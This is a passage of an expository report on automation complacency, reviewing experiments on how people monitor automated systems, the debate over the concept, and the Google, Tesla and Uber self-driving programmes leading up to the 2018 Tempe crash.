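### One failure in half an hour

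A system that fails every few minutes is hardly reliable, so researchers next made failures much rarer. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave volunteers half-hour sessions with only one failure in each. The design was similar to Loeb and Binford's, which used a single signal per hour, except that the signal was now the failure of an automated system.

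The volunteers were in three groups. One had the joystick, fuel and engine gauges together, another had only the gauges, and the third did a simple visual vigilance task in the tradition of Mackworth's clock.

The people with three tasks were worse at catching the automation's one failure than at catching engine malfunctions without automation. People can therefore monitor automation poorly even when it does not fail every few minutes.

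Molloy and Parasuraman also varied when the failure came. In the group with three tasks, more people caught it when it came in the first ten minutes of the session than in the last ten. The same thing happened in the simple vigilance task, which suggests that time on watch can produce late misses even when trust plays little part. So although the result fits complacency after 20 minutes of faultless automation, the timing alone can't distinguish complacency from an ordinary vigilance decrement.

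The people who watched only the gauges did equally well early and late. That agrees with the 1993 experiment and with Adams's earlier finding that people who watch complicated displays decline little or not at all. People seem to become less attentive to a simple display over the course of half an hour, even when they have nothing else to do, but they can stay attentive to a more complicated one unless other tasks compete for their attention.

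Each session had only one failure, so each volunteer supplied very little data. The advantage was that volunteers could not learn from an earlier failure in the same session, as Thackray and Touchstone's students may have done.

### Whether a better system gets a worse monitor

The 1993 experiment left open whether higher reliability by itself makes people monitor less well. Later experiments mostly found that it does. May and colleagues (1993) varied the automation's reliability and found that people caught more of its failures when it was less reliable. But even with the least reliable automation, they did worse than people who did the whole task by hand. People seem to leave part of the job to automation as soon as it is doing the task, even when it is unreliable.

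Bagheri and Jamieson also linked highly reliable automation to poorer detection in two studies reported in 2004. The problem was worse when people had no explanation for how the automation behaved. Someone who knows when a system is likely to fail can save their attention for those moments. But a developer can give monitors this help only for weaknesses it already knows about, and one purpose of a trial is to find unknown ones.

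*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) describes the two studies that came closest to reproducing the reliability of real equipment. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people would catch a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which got worse as people gained experience with the system. People also did worse when the displays were harder to interpret.

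The decline with experience is particularly relevant to trials. Because there are breaks between sessions, a decline from one session to the next looks more like a change in what people expect from the system than a vigilance decrement.

Trust rose with reliability in both studies, and monitoring got worse as trust rose. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on what appear to be the same two studies, adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and used it more often, were poorer monitors overall. Trust may cause people to miss failures, but missing failures may also increase trust, because someone who misses a failure has seen a system that seems to work perfectly and so has more reason to trust it than someone who caught the failure. Trust and misses could then reinforce each other, as in the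 vicious circle in which observers who overlook signals come to think that signals are rare.

Together, these experiments suggest that the 1993 experiment found no effect of reliability because its groups were small and it tested a narrow range of reliability. Its more reliable automation, at 87.5 percent, still failed twice every ten minutes.

### A failure at the wheel

Most of these experiments used gauges or radar screens, where a missed failure had no visible consequence. Failures in a driving simulator can be harder to ignore. In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues in the Netherlands tested 20 people in a simulated automated highway system, in which cars steer themselves and travel in tight groups called platoons. The gap to the vehicle ahead was one second on some drives and a quarter of a second on others.

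On one drive the automation failed, and the drivers had to take over speed control to avoid ending up ten centimetres behind another vehicle. Only half did. The other half did not respond at all, according to *Automatisch rijden*, a later set of lecture slides by de Waard.

At least some of these ten drivers probably saw the danger and waited for the car to deal with it, since the vehicle in front was so close and drivers afterwards rated this drive as the riskiest of all. In signal detection terms, this would be a strict criterion rather than weak perception. The very short gaps on other drives may have encouraged it by showing drivers that this system normally came alarmingly close to other vehicles. A test driver has a similar problem whenever a car does something that looks dangerous but has always turned out well.

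Drivers also reported less mental effort when the car drove itself, and their heart rates showed they were less activated. De Waard and his colleagues concluded that a driver who may have to take over should not have a passive role, and that the system should make its failures conspicuous. The second recommendation works only for failures the system can detect. The study also doesn't show how much the automation had impaired these drivers, because ordinary driving has no exact counterpart to an automation failure. Some drivers may also have been more willing to wait and see because they knew they couldn't be hurt in a simulator.

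### From the laboratory to a supervised stage

These experiments show that people who have other tasks to do can miss a large share of an automated system's failures, including failures they can easily recognise. The share that a test driver or someone supervising a coding agent would miss is harder to estimate.

Failures were far more common in most of the experiments than in any system close to approval. The more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment failed 12 times an hour, or 96 times in an eight-hour shift at that rate. The volunteers also spent only a few hours with the automation, while a test driver may spend months with the same car. Both differences probably make the laboratory figures too optimistic, since monitoring got worse when failures were rarer and when people had more experience with the system.

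Other differences could make the figures too pessimistic. The volunteers were not professionals, they had only brief training, and missing a failure would harm nobody. In the 1993 experiment they had ten seconds to respond, whereas a user at an approval prompt has no time limit. But the radiologists' misses in the screening clinic suggest that training and motivation don't remove the problem.

Because competing tasks played a role, the results also apply better to some monitors than others. Someone who starts a coding agent on one job and works on another is in much the same position as the volunteers with three tasks, because their own work needs attention now and the agent probably doesn't. Designers can change how such a person divides their time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that returning an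 automated task to the person at intervals improved monitoring.

A test driver whose only duty is to watch the road and the car is more like the volunteers who had only the gauges, and those volunteers monitored well. But they worked in short sessions, with a researcher's full attention and no phone to look at. Giving drivers no other duties may not be enough to keep them alert, because a driver alone in a car for hours can find a competing task. The experiments suggest that this driver will then miss failures, but they can't explain why the driver picked up the phone, because researchers chose the competing tasks in every experiment that had them.

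## The dispute over why monitors stop checking, 2000 to 2010

By 2000, psychologists knew that busy people miss many of an automated system's failures, and they usually blamed complacency. Over the next decade, critics disputed this explanation. Some argued that it is sensible to check a reliable system less, so missing a failure doesn't prove that the monitor did anything wrong. Others thought that calling a missed failure "complacency" only renamed it without explaining it. The cause affects how a company should respond when a monitor misses failures, because retraining might help someone who checks too little but not someone who already checks as well as the job allows.

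The term "complacency" came into this research from aviation. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) cites a 1976 manual for classifying pilots' incident reports, which defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981, the psychologist Earl Wiener called it "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Prinzel, a NASA researcher, wrote that his colleagues agreed complacency was a serious problem but had little consensus on what it was or how to measure it. Both definitions describe a state of mind, but experimenters had mostly counted the failures people missed and inferred the state of mind from them.

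### When checking stops paying

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from a missed failure alone in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will be looking elsewhere during some failures. A missed failure therefore proves complacency only if the person checked less often than the best possible schedule requires. Moray (2003) called a monitor who checks too little "complacent", one who checks too much "sceptical", and one who checks the right amount "eutactic", from the Greek for "well ordered".

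The detection rates in the 1993 experiment with three tasks don't alone show which group of volunteers was closer to the best schedule for checking the gauges. A faulty gauge stayed out of range for ten seconds. If volunteers glanced at the gauges at regular intervals and noticed any fault that was showing, someone who glanced every 20 seconds would catch half the faults. If the other two tasks made 20 seconds the best interval, a perfect monitor would miss the other half. On the same assumptions about glancing, the volunteers with constant automation, who caught 33 percent of the faults, checked about every 30 seconds, and those with variable automation, who caught 82 percent, checked about every 12 seconds.

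To find the best schedule, we need to know what a look costs and what it might save. Let c be the cost of a look, p the chance that there is a failure to catch at that moment, and L the loss if nobody catches it. If a look always catches a failure, it saves pL on average, so it is worth taking as long as

pL > c

If L is 1,000 times c, looking is worthwhile while p is above 1 in 1,000. If one look in 100 finds a failure, each look prevents an average loss of 10c. At 1 in 1,000, the average loss prevented equals c, so looking has no net benefit. At 1 in 5,000, it is only 0.2c, and a sensible person would rather do something else.

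In this simple version, the monitor goes straight from looking every time to never looking. But many failures last until somebody finds them, so the chance that something is wrong grows with the time since the last look. Suppose failures begin at a rate of λ per hour and each does h worth of damage per hour until the monitor finds it. Someone who looks every T hours spends c/T per hour on looking and loses λhT/2 per hour to failures, since each failure waits T/2 on average. The total is lowest when

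T = √(2c/(λh))

If a system fails a hundredth as often, the monitor should therefore check it a tenth as often. Each failure then goes unnoticed for ten times as long on average, even though the monitor has done nothing wrong.

### Who pays for a missed failure

These calculations assume that the person who makes the effort to check also suffers the loss from a missed failure. In a public trial, the monitor makes that effort and endures the boredom, but a stranger, such as a pedestrian, suffers most of the loss.

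Suppose again that a missed failure does 1,000c of harm, but only 50c of it falls on the monitor, as guilt or a lost job. Looking is then worthwhile for the monitor only until p falls below 1 in 50, although it remains worthwhile for everyone together until p falls below 1 in 1,000. A monitor who considers only their own share of the harm therefore stops looking when the expected public benefit of a look is still 20 times the effort it takes.

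An employer can narrow the gap by rewarding attention or punishing lapses, and a court can punish lapses after a crash, as happened to the Tempe operator. But the loss in the formula also leaves out the monitor's second job, which is to supply evidence. When a test driver catches a failure, the developer can correct the fault in every car and consider it when judging whether the system is ready. Each look is therefore worth more than the immediate harm it prevents, so the trial may need the monitor to keep looking even when p is below 1 in 1,000. A monitor who has stopped looking is also less likely to notice if p rises again, for example after a software update.

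So Moray and Inagaki's argument may excuse a monitor who checks less, but it doesn't justify a trial that depends on that monitor's checking.

### The case against the word

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who both study human error and safety, thought the concept of complacency was itself the problem. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers had adopted without giving it scientific content.

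They argued that such a model replaces one label with another when it should break a large idea into measurable parts. The aviation definitions, for example, describe a complacent pilot as self-satisfied or as having a low index of suspicion, but an experimenter still can't tell from either description what to record.

They also argued that nobody could prove a folk model wrong. Dekker later illustrated this in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) with an imaginary exchange from the psychologist John Flach. An investigator says that a pilot lost track of the situation because the pilot was complacent. When asked how anyone knows the pilot was complacent, the investigator answers that the pilot lost track of the situation. No observation could count against this explanation, because the only evidence of complacency is the lapse it is supposed to explain.

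Their last criticism was that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, gives examples in its article *Complacency*. Investigators or pilots have used the word "complacency" to describe a police helicopter crew that flew on into worsening weather, a miscalculated take-off and an organisation's whole approach to sports parachuting. These cases have little in common with a person missing a faulty gauge while steering with a joystick.

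Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on what people do. In a supervised stage, this might mean recording where the test driver looked and how long each takeover took, without trying to decide whether the driver was complacent.

Dekker's 2015 article added a moral objection. He described a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. In hindsight, anyone can find something the operator didn't know, and a technical term makes this gap sound like a cause of the accident. He thought researchers who supplied such terms shared responsibility for how courts used them.

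Hollnagel and Dekker extended the criticism to their whole field in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). They argue that engineers treat people as unreliable machine parts and try to remove the variation in how they work, although systems keep running because people adapt to what the designers failed to foresee. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had to rearrange a new monitoring display before every operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The argument has some force against a trial whose designer assumes that the human monitor will detect failures at a constant rate. But adaptation is also part of the problem, since people adapt to a system that seldom fails by looking at it less.

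The charge of circularity is stronger against accident investigators than against experimenters. An investigator usually has one crash and nothing to compare it with, whereas the 1993 researchers compared groups who faced equally visible faults under different conditions. Their results could have come out the other way, as Thackray and Touchstone's did. Dekker also goes too far when he says that Moray and Inagaki showed complacency to be "in a word, nonsense". Moray and Inagaki defined complacency as checking less often than the best schedule requires, which gave other researchers a way to test for it.

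### The reply

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation against their critics. They argued that researchers can measure all three from behaviour, bodily signs and questionnaires, and can support these measures with computer models. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, so predictions based on them can fail. The exchange had become heated by then, and they complained that the critics had caricatured one of their design frameworks as "abracadabra".

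None of these three concepts is complacency, although trust comes close. A researcher can ask people how much they trust a system before it fails, then see whether the more trusting ones miss more, which avoids Flach's circle. Prinzel reports findings that trust drops after a malfunction and recovers if no others follow. He also cites Riley's finding that whether people rely on automation depends on their self-confidence, workload and skill as well as their trust. This supports the claim that trust and behaviour are separate, and it means a developer can't measure how much monitors check by asking how much they trust the system.

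*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) suggests that both sides were partly right. It describes a simulation, built from a network of simple connected units, that reproduced the main complacency effect and the benefits of variable reliability and of returning control to the operator from time to time. The pattern is therefore regular enough to model, as its defenders said. But such a network can't be self-satisfied, so the model also supports the critics' view that the pattern can be explained without that state of mind.

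### The synthesis of 2010

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined research on complacency with research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it properly. They explained both mainly by where people direct their attention.

In their account, a person's attitudes, the system's reliability and the demands of the moment together determine how much attention the automated task receives. When other tasks need attention, the person shifts some of it away from the automated task. This usually does no harm, because the system usually works. The person takes this as a sign that less checking is safe, and shifts a little more attention away next time. A failure can interrupt this loop, but only if the person notices it or suffers its effects.

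Moray and Inagaki's sensible monitor also learns from uneventful periods, but more slowly. If L is 1,000 times c, the monitor would need about 3,000 looks in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that p was below 1 in 1,000. A period without looking adds much less, since it rules out only failures that would have attracted attention anyway. In the feedback loop, an hour of not looking can reassure a person as much as an hour of careful checks. An experimenter could test between the two accounts by giving people uneventful periods of equal length, with frequent checks in some and few in others, and measuring how much they checked afterwards.

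### Experts, practice and training

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. A company therefore cannot solve the problem just by hiring for experience. They also found automation bias in experts, and in teams as well as individuals.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail of a simulated aircraft. A computer aid helped them when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, often because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

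Eye-movement studies tested whether people miss failures because they stop looking. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers and linked missed conflicts between aircraft to fewer glances at the radar, which fits the attention account. But Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) had found that moving automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where they were easier to see, didn't stop volunteers from monitoring them poorly when the automation's reliability was constant.

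Manzey and colleagues' experiment shows more precisely how people can look and still miss a failure. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that proposed a diagnosis, and a fourth group had none. The readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which ones each student opened. They also analyzed the task to determine which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis.

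The researchers told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. Over about two hours, it gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Yet while the aid was working correctly, the students using it had made 93.5 percent of the necessary checks, and this share did not fall over time. They saved effort by opening fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. These students had spent no longer on each reading than usual, while those who caught the error had slowed down. Some of the 11 may have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid, and others may have looked at the readings without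 taking them in.

Those 11 students were not complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard, because they made all the necessary checks. A count of glances or clicks therefore can't show that a monitor is doing the job well.

Seeing failures helps more than warnings do. In earlier experiments with a similar task, Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who had seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had never seen it fail. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected behaviour more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses did. Developers can therefore use failures in training to make monitors more careful, but they can't assume the effect will last through months of good performance, because these experiments took only hours.

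Personality also makes some difference. Prinzel found that people with more confidence in their own monitoring were less prone to complacency, but they also used automation less to manage their workload. A company that selects such people may reduce complacency but leave them with more work than they can comfortably handle.

### How far the data decide

The accounts lead to different predictions about how checking changes with experience. If people are sensibly saving effort, they should skip checks that take more effort than they are worth and move closer to the best schedule as they learn. If the feedback loop is responsible, they should check less often than that schedule requires, and even less often the longer nothing goes wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel claim that once researchers have measured what people look at and how they respond, the word "complacency" adds nothing to the prediction.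 They don't offer a competing prediction about how checking changes.

Manzey and colleagues' results partly support the view that people save effort sensibly. The students mainly dropped the less useful checks, and they skipped more when checking took more effort, completing 97.6 percent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the most complex. But an account based only on how often people look can't explain the 11 students who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

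In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the best schedule for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. When they applied their model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently overall than the others did, which looks like complacency. However, this group's monitoring became more efficient over time, while the feedback loop should have made it less efficient.

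Their model also gave the same best schedule however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule a more reliable system should be checked less often. The best schedule evidently depends on the costs and task structure that a researcher puts into the model. Moray and Inagaki were right to ask for a standard, but two researchers could set different standards and disagree about whether the same person was complacent.

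Even without an agreed schedule for checking, the 1993 experiment provides some evidence that the volunteers with constant automation checked too little. Those with variable automation caught more failures without neglecting their other tasks, so the constant group could probably have checked the gauges more often without doing worse at anything the researchers measured. Someone who thinks the constant group checked sensibly could reply that extra checks took effort, which the scores did not reflect. That is possible, but it would mean that the volunteers cared more about saving a little effort than about catching the failures they had agreed to catch.

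The evidence supports Moray and Inagaki's warning that a miss does not prove complacency, but not the stronger claim that people who check less are usually checking optimally. The evidence for the attention account is strongest when people have competing tasks. None of these experiments put a stranger at risk, so they cannot show how far a monitor in a public trial would fall short of the checking the public would want.

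## Road programmes that relied on a human monitor, 2012 to early 2018

Between 2012 and early 2018, Google, Tesla and Uber all relied on people to supervise automated driving on public roads. Laboratory researchers had decided how often the automation failed and what else the monitor had to do, but drivers on the road found their own distractions, and a missed failure could kill someone. Google lent self-driving cars to its employees for their commutes, Tesla sold driver assistance to the public, and Uber hired and trained operators to test its cars in Arizona.

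### Google's commuters

Google began its self-driving project in 2009 by challenging a few engineers to complete ten 100-mile routes without human intervention. The project later became a separate company, Waymo. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, said in a speech that the engineers had succeeded within about a year (Waymo, 2019). Google then looked for a way to sell the technology. Its first idea was a car that would drive itself on highways while the driver watched with hands off the wheel. Staff called it "AutoPilot", the name Tesla later gave its own system.

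Waymo's earliest account of the trial is *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). In the autumn of 2012, Google lent Lexus cars to volunteers among its employees who did not work on the project. The volunteers drove onto the highway, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera would film them. Krafcik later added that Google had warned them it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

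The volunteers liked the cars, and one woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the cameras soon showed people neglecting the road, including a man who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop so he could charge his phone. In his speech, Krafcik described others texting, putting on make-up and curling their eyelashes. One driver fell asleep at about 56 mph, and Google ended the trial after a few weeks.

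Accounts of the trial's date differ. Fortune (2015), which covered Google's account in the project's monthly report for October 2015, also places the trial in 2012. Krafcik dated it to early 2013 in his speech, and in a late-2020 interview with the Financial Times he said it began around February 2013 and ended within a month. The 2012 start date is probably more accurate, because the 2015 account is closer to the events. The number of volunteers is also uncertain. Krafcik spoke of dozens, while Fortune (2016) reports that Chris Urmson, then the project's director, put it at 140.

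Waymo's two accounts don't give the share of volunteers who stopped watching or describe any volunteer missing a failure, so the trial provides no miss rate. The sleeping driver is an ambiguous example. Krafcik blamed the confidence the driver had gained from a week or so of the car's good performance, but the driver was commuting before dawn and may have been short of sleep. The volunteers who were awake are better evidence, because some turned their attention to something else within weeks even though they had promised to watch, knew about the camera and could lose a car they enjoyed.

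Google considered keeping the product and adding features to hold the driver's attention. It was discouraged by what it called the handoff problem, the difficulty of getting a driver ready to take control when the car needs help. In a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study cited in Google's 2015 account, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at highway speed. Even after taking over, a driver might not understand the surrounding traffic well enough to make the right decision.

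The company decided to build cars that would need no driver, partly because they could also carry people who cannot drive. But it still needed people to supervise its test cars. Waymo did not begin testing without a trained driver behind the wheel until 2017, and only on a small scale.

Waymo told the *New York Times* that its test drivers went about 5,600 miles between takeovers on California roads in 2017, according to 12 News, an Arizona television station. At an average of 30 mph, a driver would go almost 190 hours between takeovers. Professional drivers may well watch more carefully than commuters, but Google's videos gave the company no reason to assume that they would do so for 190 hours. Neither of the company's accounts explains how it kept its test drivers attentive.

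### Tesla's Autopilot and the Williston crash

Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015, the same month Google published its reasons for abandoning a similar product. Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with automatic steering within a lane. It was driver assistance, but Tesla's customers had much the same job as a test driver. The owner's manual told them to stay fully attentive and keep their hands on the wheel at all times.

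On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic, and it neither braked nor warned the driver. He did not brake or steer either, although the NTSB calculated that he and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond. His last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed, almost two minutes before the crash. Police cited the truck driver for failing to give way.

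Autopilot measured turning force on the steering wheel to check whether the driver was engaged. The weight of a hand was enough to register. If the system detected no force for long enough, it displayed a message on the instrument panel telling the driver to hold the wheel, followed by a chime, then a louder chime and a final message. If the driver ignored all of these, the car slowed to a stop in its lane. Above 45 mph, the first message came after one to five minutes, depending on conditions such as whether a vehicle was ahead. At lower speeds, it came only on certain curves. The driver could reset the sequence any number of times by touching the wheel.

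The Williston driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip. While it was on, the system detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. The longest gap between detections was nearly six minutes. The first message appeared seven times and the first chime sounded six times, but the warnings never escalated to the second chime. He seems to have learned that touching the wheel for a few seconds would silence the warnings.

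The 25 seconds do not show how long he looked at the road, because a driver can watch the road with his hands in his lap or hold the wheel while reading a message. The NTSB concluded for this reason that force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. It still found that this driver had been inattentive, given his long hands-off periods and his failure to react to the truck, but it could not determine why. Investigators found no evidence that he was tired or using a device, but the crash had damaged his phone and one of his laptops too badly for them to be sure.

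Tesla changed the warnings in September 2016. Above 45 mph, on the types of road it considered suitable, the first warning now came after two minutes, or three if the car was following another vehicle. After three warnings, the driver lost automatic steering for an hour or until he restarted the car. A driver who behaved as the Williston driver did would have lost it before reaching the truck. The penalty gave drivers a reason to respond before a warning came, but they could still avoid the warnings without looking at the road.

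Stricter designs were available. A United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in early 2018, required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled switch-off after a minute. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 had an infrared camera that tracked the driver's head. In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that makers of cars like Tesla's find a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged.

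### Uber's operators in Arizona

Uber had more control over its monitors than Google or Tesla had over theirs, because it chose them, trained them and paid them to watch. At the time of the Tempe crash, its self-driving division had 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors there. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, a background document from the crash investigation, describes the operators' work. They drove mainly on an 11.2-mile loop through the city, in shifts that covered most of the day and night. They attended a briefing on the latest software each shift and a debriefing with a supervisor afterwards.

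Uber allowed operators to drive for up to ten hours. It required a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most four and a half hours of continuous driving, and recommended one after two and a half hours. In Mackworth's clock test, by comparison, most of the decline in detection came within the first hour.

#### Training and rules

New operators trained for at least three weeks. According to the NTSB, the first week covered company policies and how to handle the test car. In the second, trainees practised on a closed course with obstacles, including motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. They learned to look for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and they studied the system's limitations. They had to pass a written test and a driving test to continue. In the final week they went out on public roads with a mentor, who decided whether they were ready.

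Uber required operators to hold their hands just over the wheel and a foot over the brake, both to keep them vigilant and to speed up a takeover. This probably did save time for an operator who had seen a hazard. But an operator could maintain the posture without paying attention to the road, a weakness it shared with the written logs that Bainbridge criticized in industrial plants.

Uber also banned operators from using hand-held phones while driving a test car, even when the car was stopped in traffic. Posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the rule. Uber classed any physical use of a phone at the wheel as a critical offence, and the stated penalty was dismissal. But the ban was part of a larger policy booklet, and operators did not sign it separately.

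#### Camera checks

Each car had a camera facing the operator. Uber told investigators that managers checked the video at random, but also that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone might have broken a rule. Uber could not document how often the checks took place because it recorded only those that found an offence.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although the stated penalty was dismissal.

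Calculating a rate of phone use from the 18 cases would require knowing how many operators Uber checked. Like a count of a test car's failures, the figure includes only what someone noticed, and Uber made so few checks that the true number of offenders was probably higher. Even so, Uber should have concluded from 18 cases in eleven months that training and a ban were not enough.

12 News, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Thirteen miles is roughly one lap of the Tempe loop, or half an hour at an average of 25 mph. Molloy and Parasuraman's volunteers faced a similar rate, with one failure in each half-hour session, and monitored poorly when they had other tasks. The comparison is loose, because many of the interventions may have been precautionary or have concerned minor problems. But it suggests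 that a monitor's attention can lapse long before the system is reliable enough to run without one.

Uber also judged its progress by how often operators intervened. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes a weekly performance report that noted "strong improvement" in cars on a loop at Arizona State University after they drove 449 miles without a critical intervention. That figure could also have risen if an operator was looking at a phone and failed to intervene when needed.

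#### From two operators to one

Uber originally put two people in each car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and took over when necessary. The other sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's planned path and made notes on unusual events. The second operator also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the operations centre.

In September and October 2017, Uber gave the person in the driver's seat both jobs, monitoring and logging. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites a *New York Times* report that Uber went ahead despite some employees' safety concerns.

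The tablet made logging easier, but the person doing it now also had to watch the road. The NTSB pointed out that the sole operator had more to do than before and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Extra tasks had made monitoring much worse in the 1993 experiments, but tagging was much lighter work than those tasks, so the tablet alone would probably not have caused as large a decline.

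The loss of the second operator was more serious. The NTSB said the second operator could spot a hazard and act on it, and that their presence reminded the driver of the job. This protection was imperfect because the second operator spent part of the time looking at a laptop, but a driver would still find it harder to use a phone unnoticed with a colleague in the next seat.

Having operators work alone also weakened the camera checks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*, Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules. Managers usually looked at the video only after such a report, and an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to make one. Uber could have compensated by checking more video, but the NTSB found that it rarely checked any.

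### What the companies could have known by early 2018

Uber made this change while the risks of relying on a monitor were getting unusual publicity. Research on complacency had been available for decades, and Parasuraman and Manzey had reviewed it in 2010. The NTSB cited that review and the 1993 experiments in its Williston report in September 2017, when it wrote that people are poor at monitoring automation. Business Insider's *Waymo CEO John Krafcik explains why systems like Tesla's Autopilot could be a 'big problem'* reported that Krafcik said the same week that Google had ended its trial early because employees repeatedly lost focus. By 1 November, he had also revealed that testers had fallen asleep, according to CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep* (2017).

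In Uber's defence, little of this evidence concerned professional test drivers. Google's volunteers were commuters, Tesla's drivers were customers, and the NTSB addressed its recommendation on detecting driver engagement to makers of driver-assistance systems. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium did not publish its advice on selecting and overseeing test drivers until 2019. Uber could not have learned from any published experiment how many failures a trained operator would miss after months in the same car. A manager might reasonably have hoped that paid staff would do better than volunteers.

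The evidence already available to Uber made that hope hard to maintain. The 2010 review had found complacency in experts as well as novices, and Uber's own checks were catching trained operators using their phones. Uber also had a camera in every car, so before deciding to leave operators alone, it could have measured how often they looked away.

Google responded most decisively, although it relied on its own videos and its remedy covered only the future product. Tesla shortened the time before a warning and penalized drivers who kept ignoring the wheel, but it still monitored their hands rather than their attention. Uber removed a safeguard without adding a comparable one. In February 2018, it reminded supervisors that operators who felt too tired to drive could go home without being disciplined. This was sensible advice about lack of sleep, but it didn't address rested operators who stopped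 watching. The Tempe crash happened the following month, with only one operator in the car.

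## The Tempe crash of March 2018 and the question of responsibility

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The software was driving, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. The NTSB had the software's log and video of Vasquez, so it could compare what the car had detected with where she was looking. Its findings explain how Vasquez failed to see Herzberg in time but have not settled who was responsible.

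### The last six seconds

Vasquez was finishing her second lap of the 11.2-mile test route, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The car came round a long curve under a freeway onto a straight stretch with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Signs prohibited crossing there, although a brick pattern on the median looked like a path. Street lights lit the road.

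The table combines the software's log with the NTSB's analysis of the video.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | A vehicle, driving along the next lane | The car leaves the curve, 243 feet from the point of impact |
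| 3.8 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, riding along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, standing partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 1 | | Vasquez looks up |
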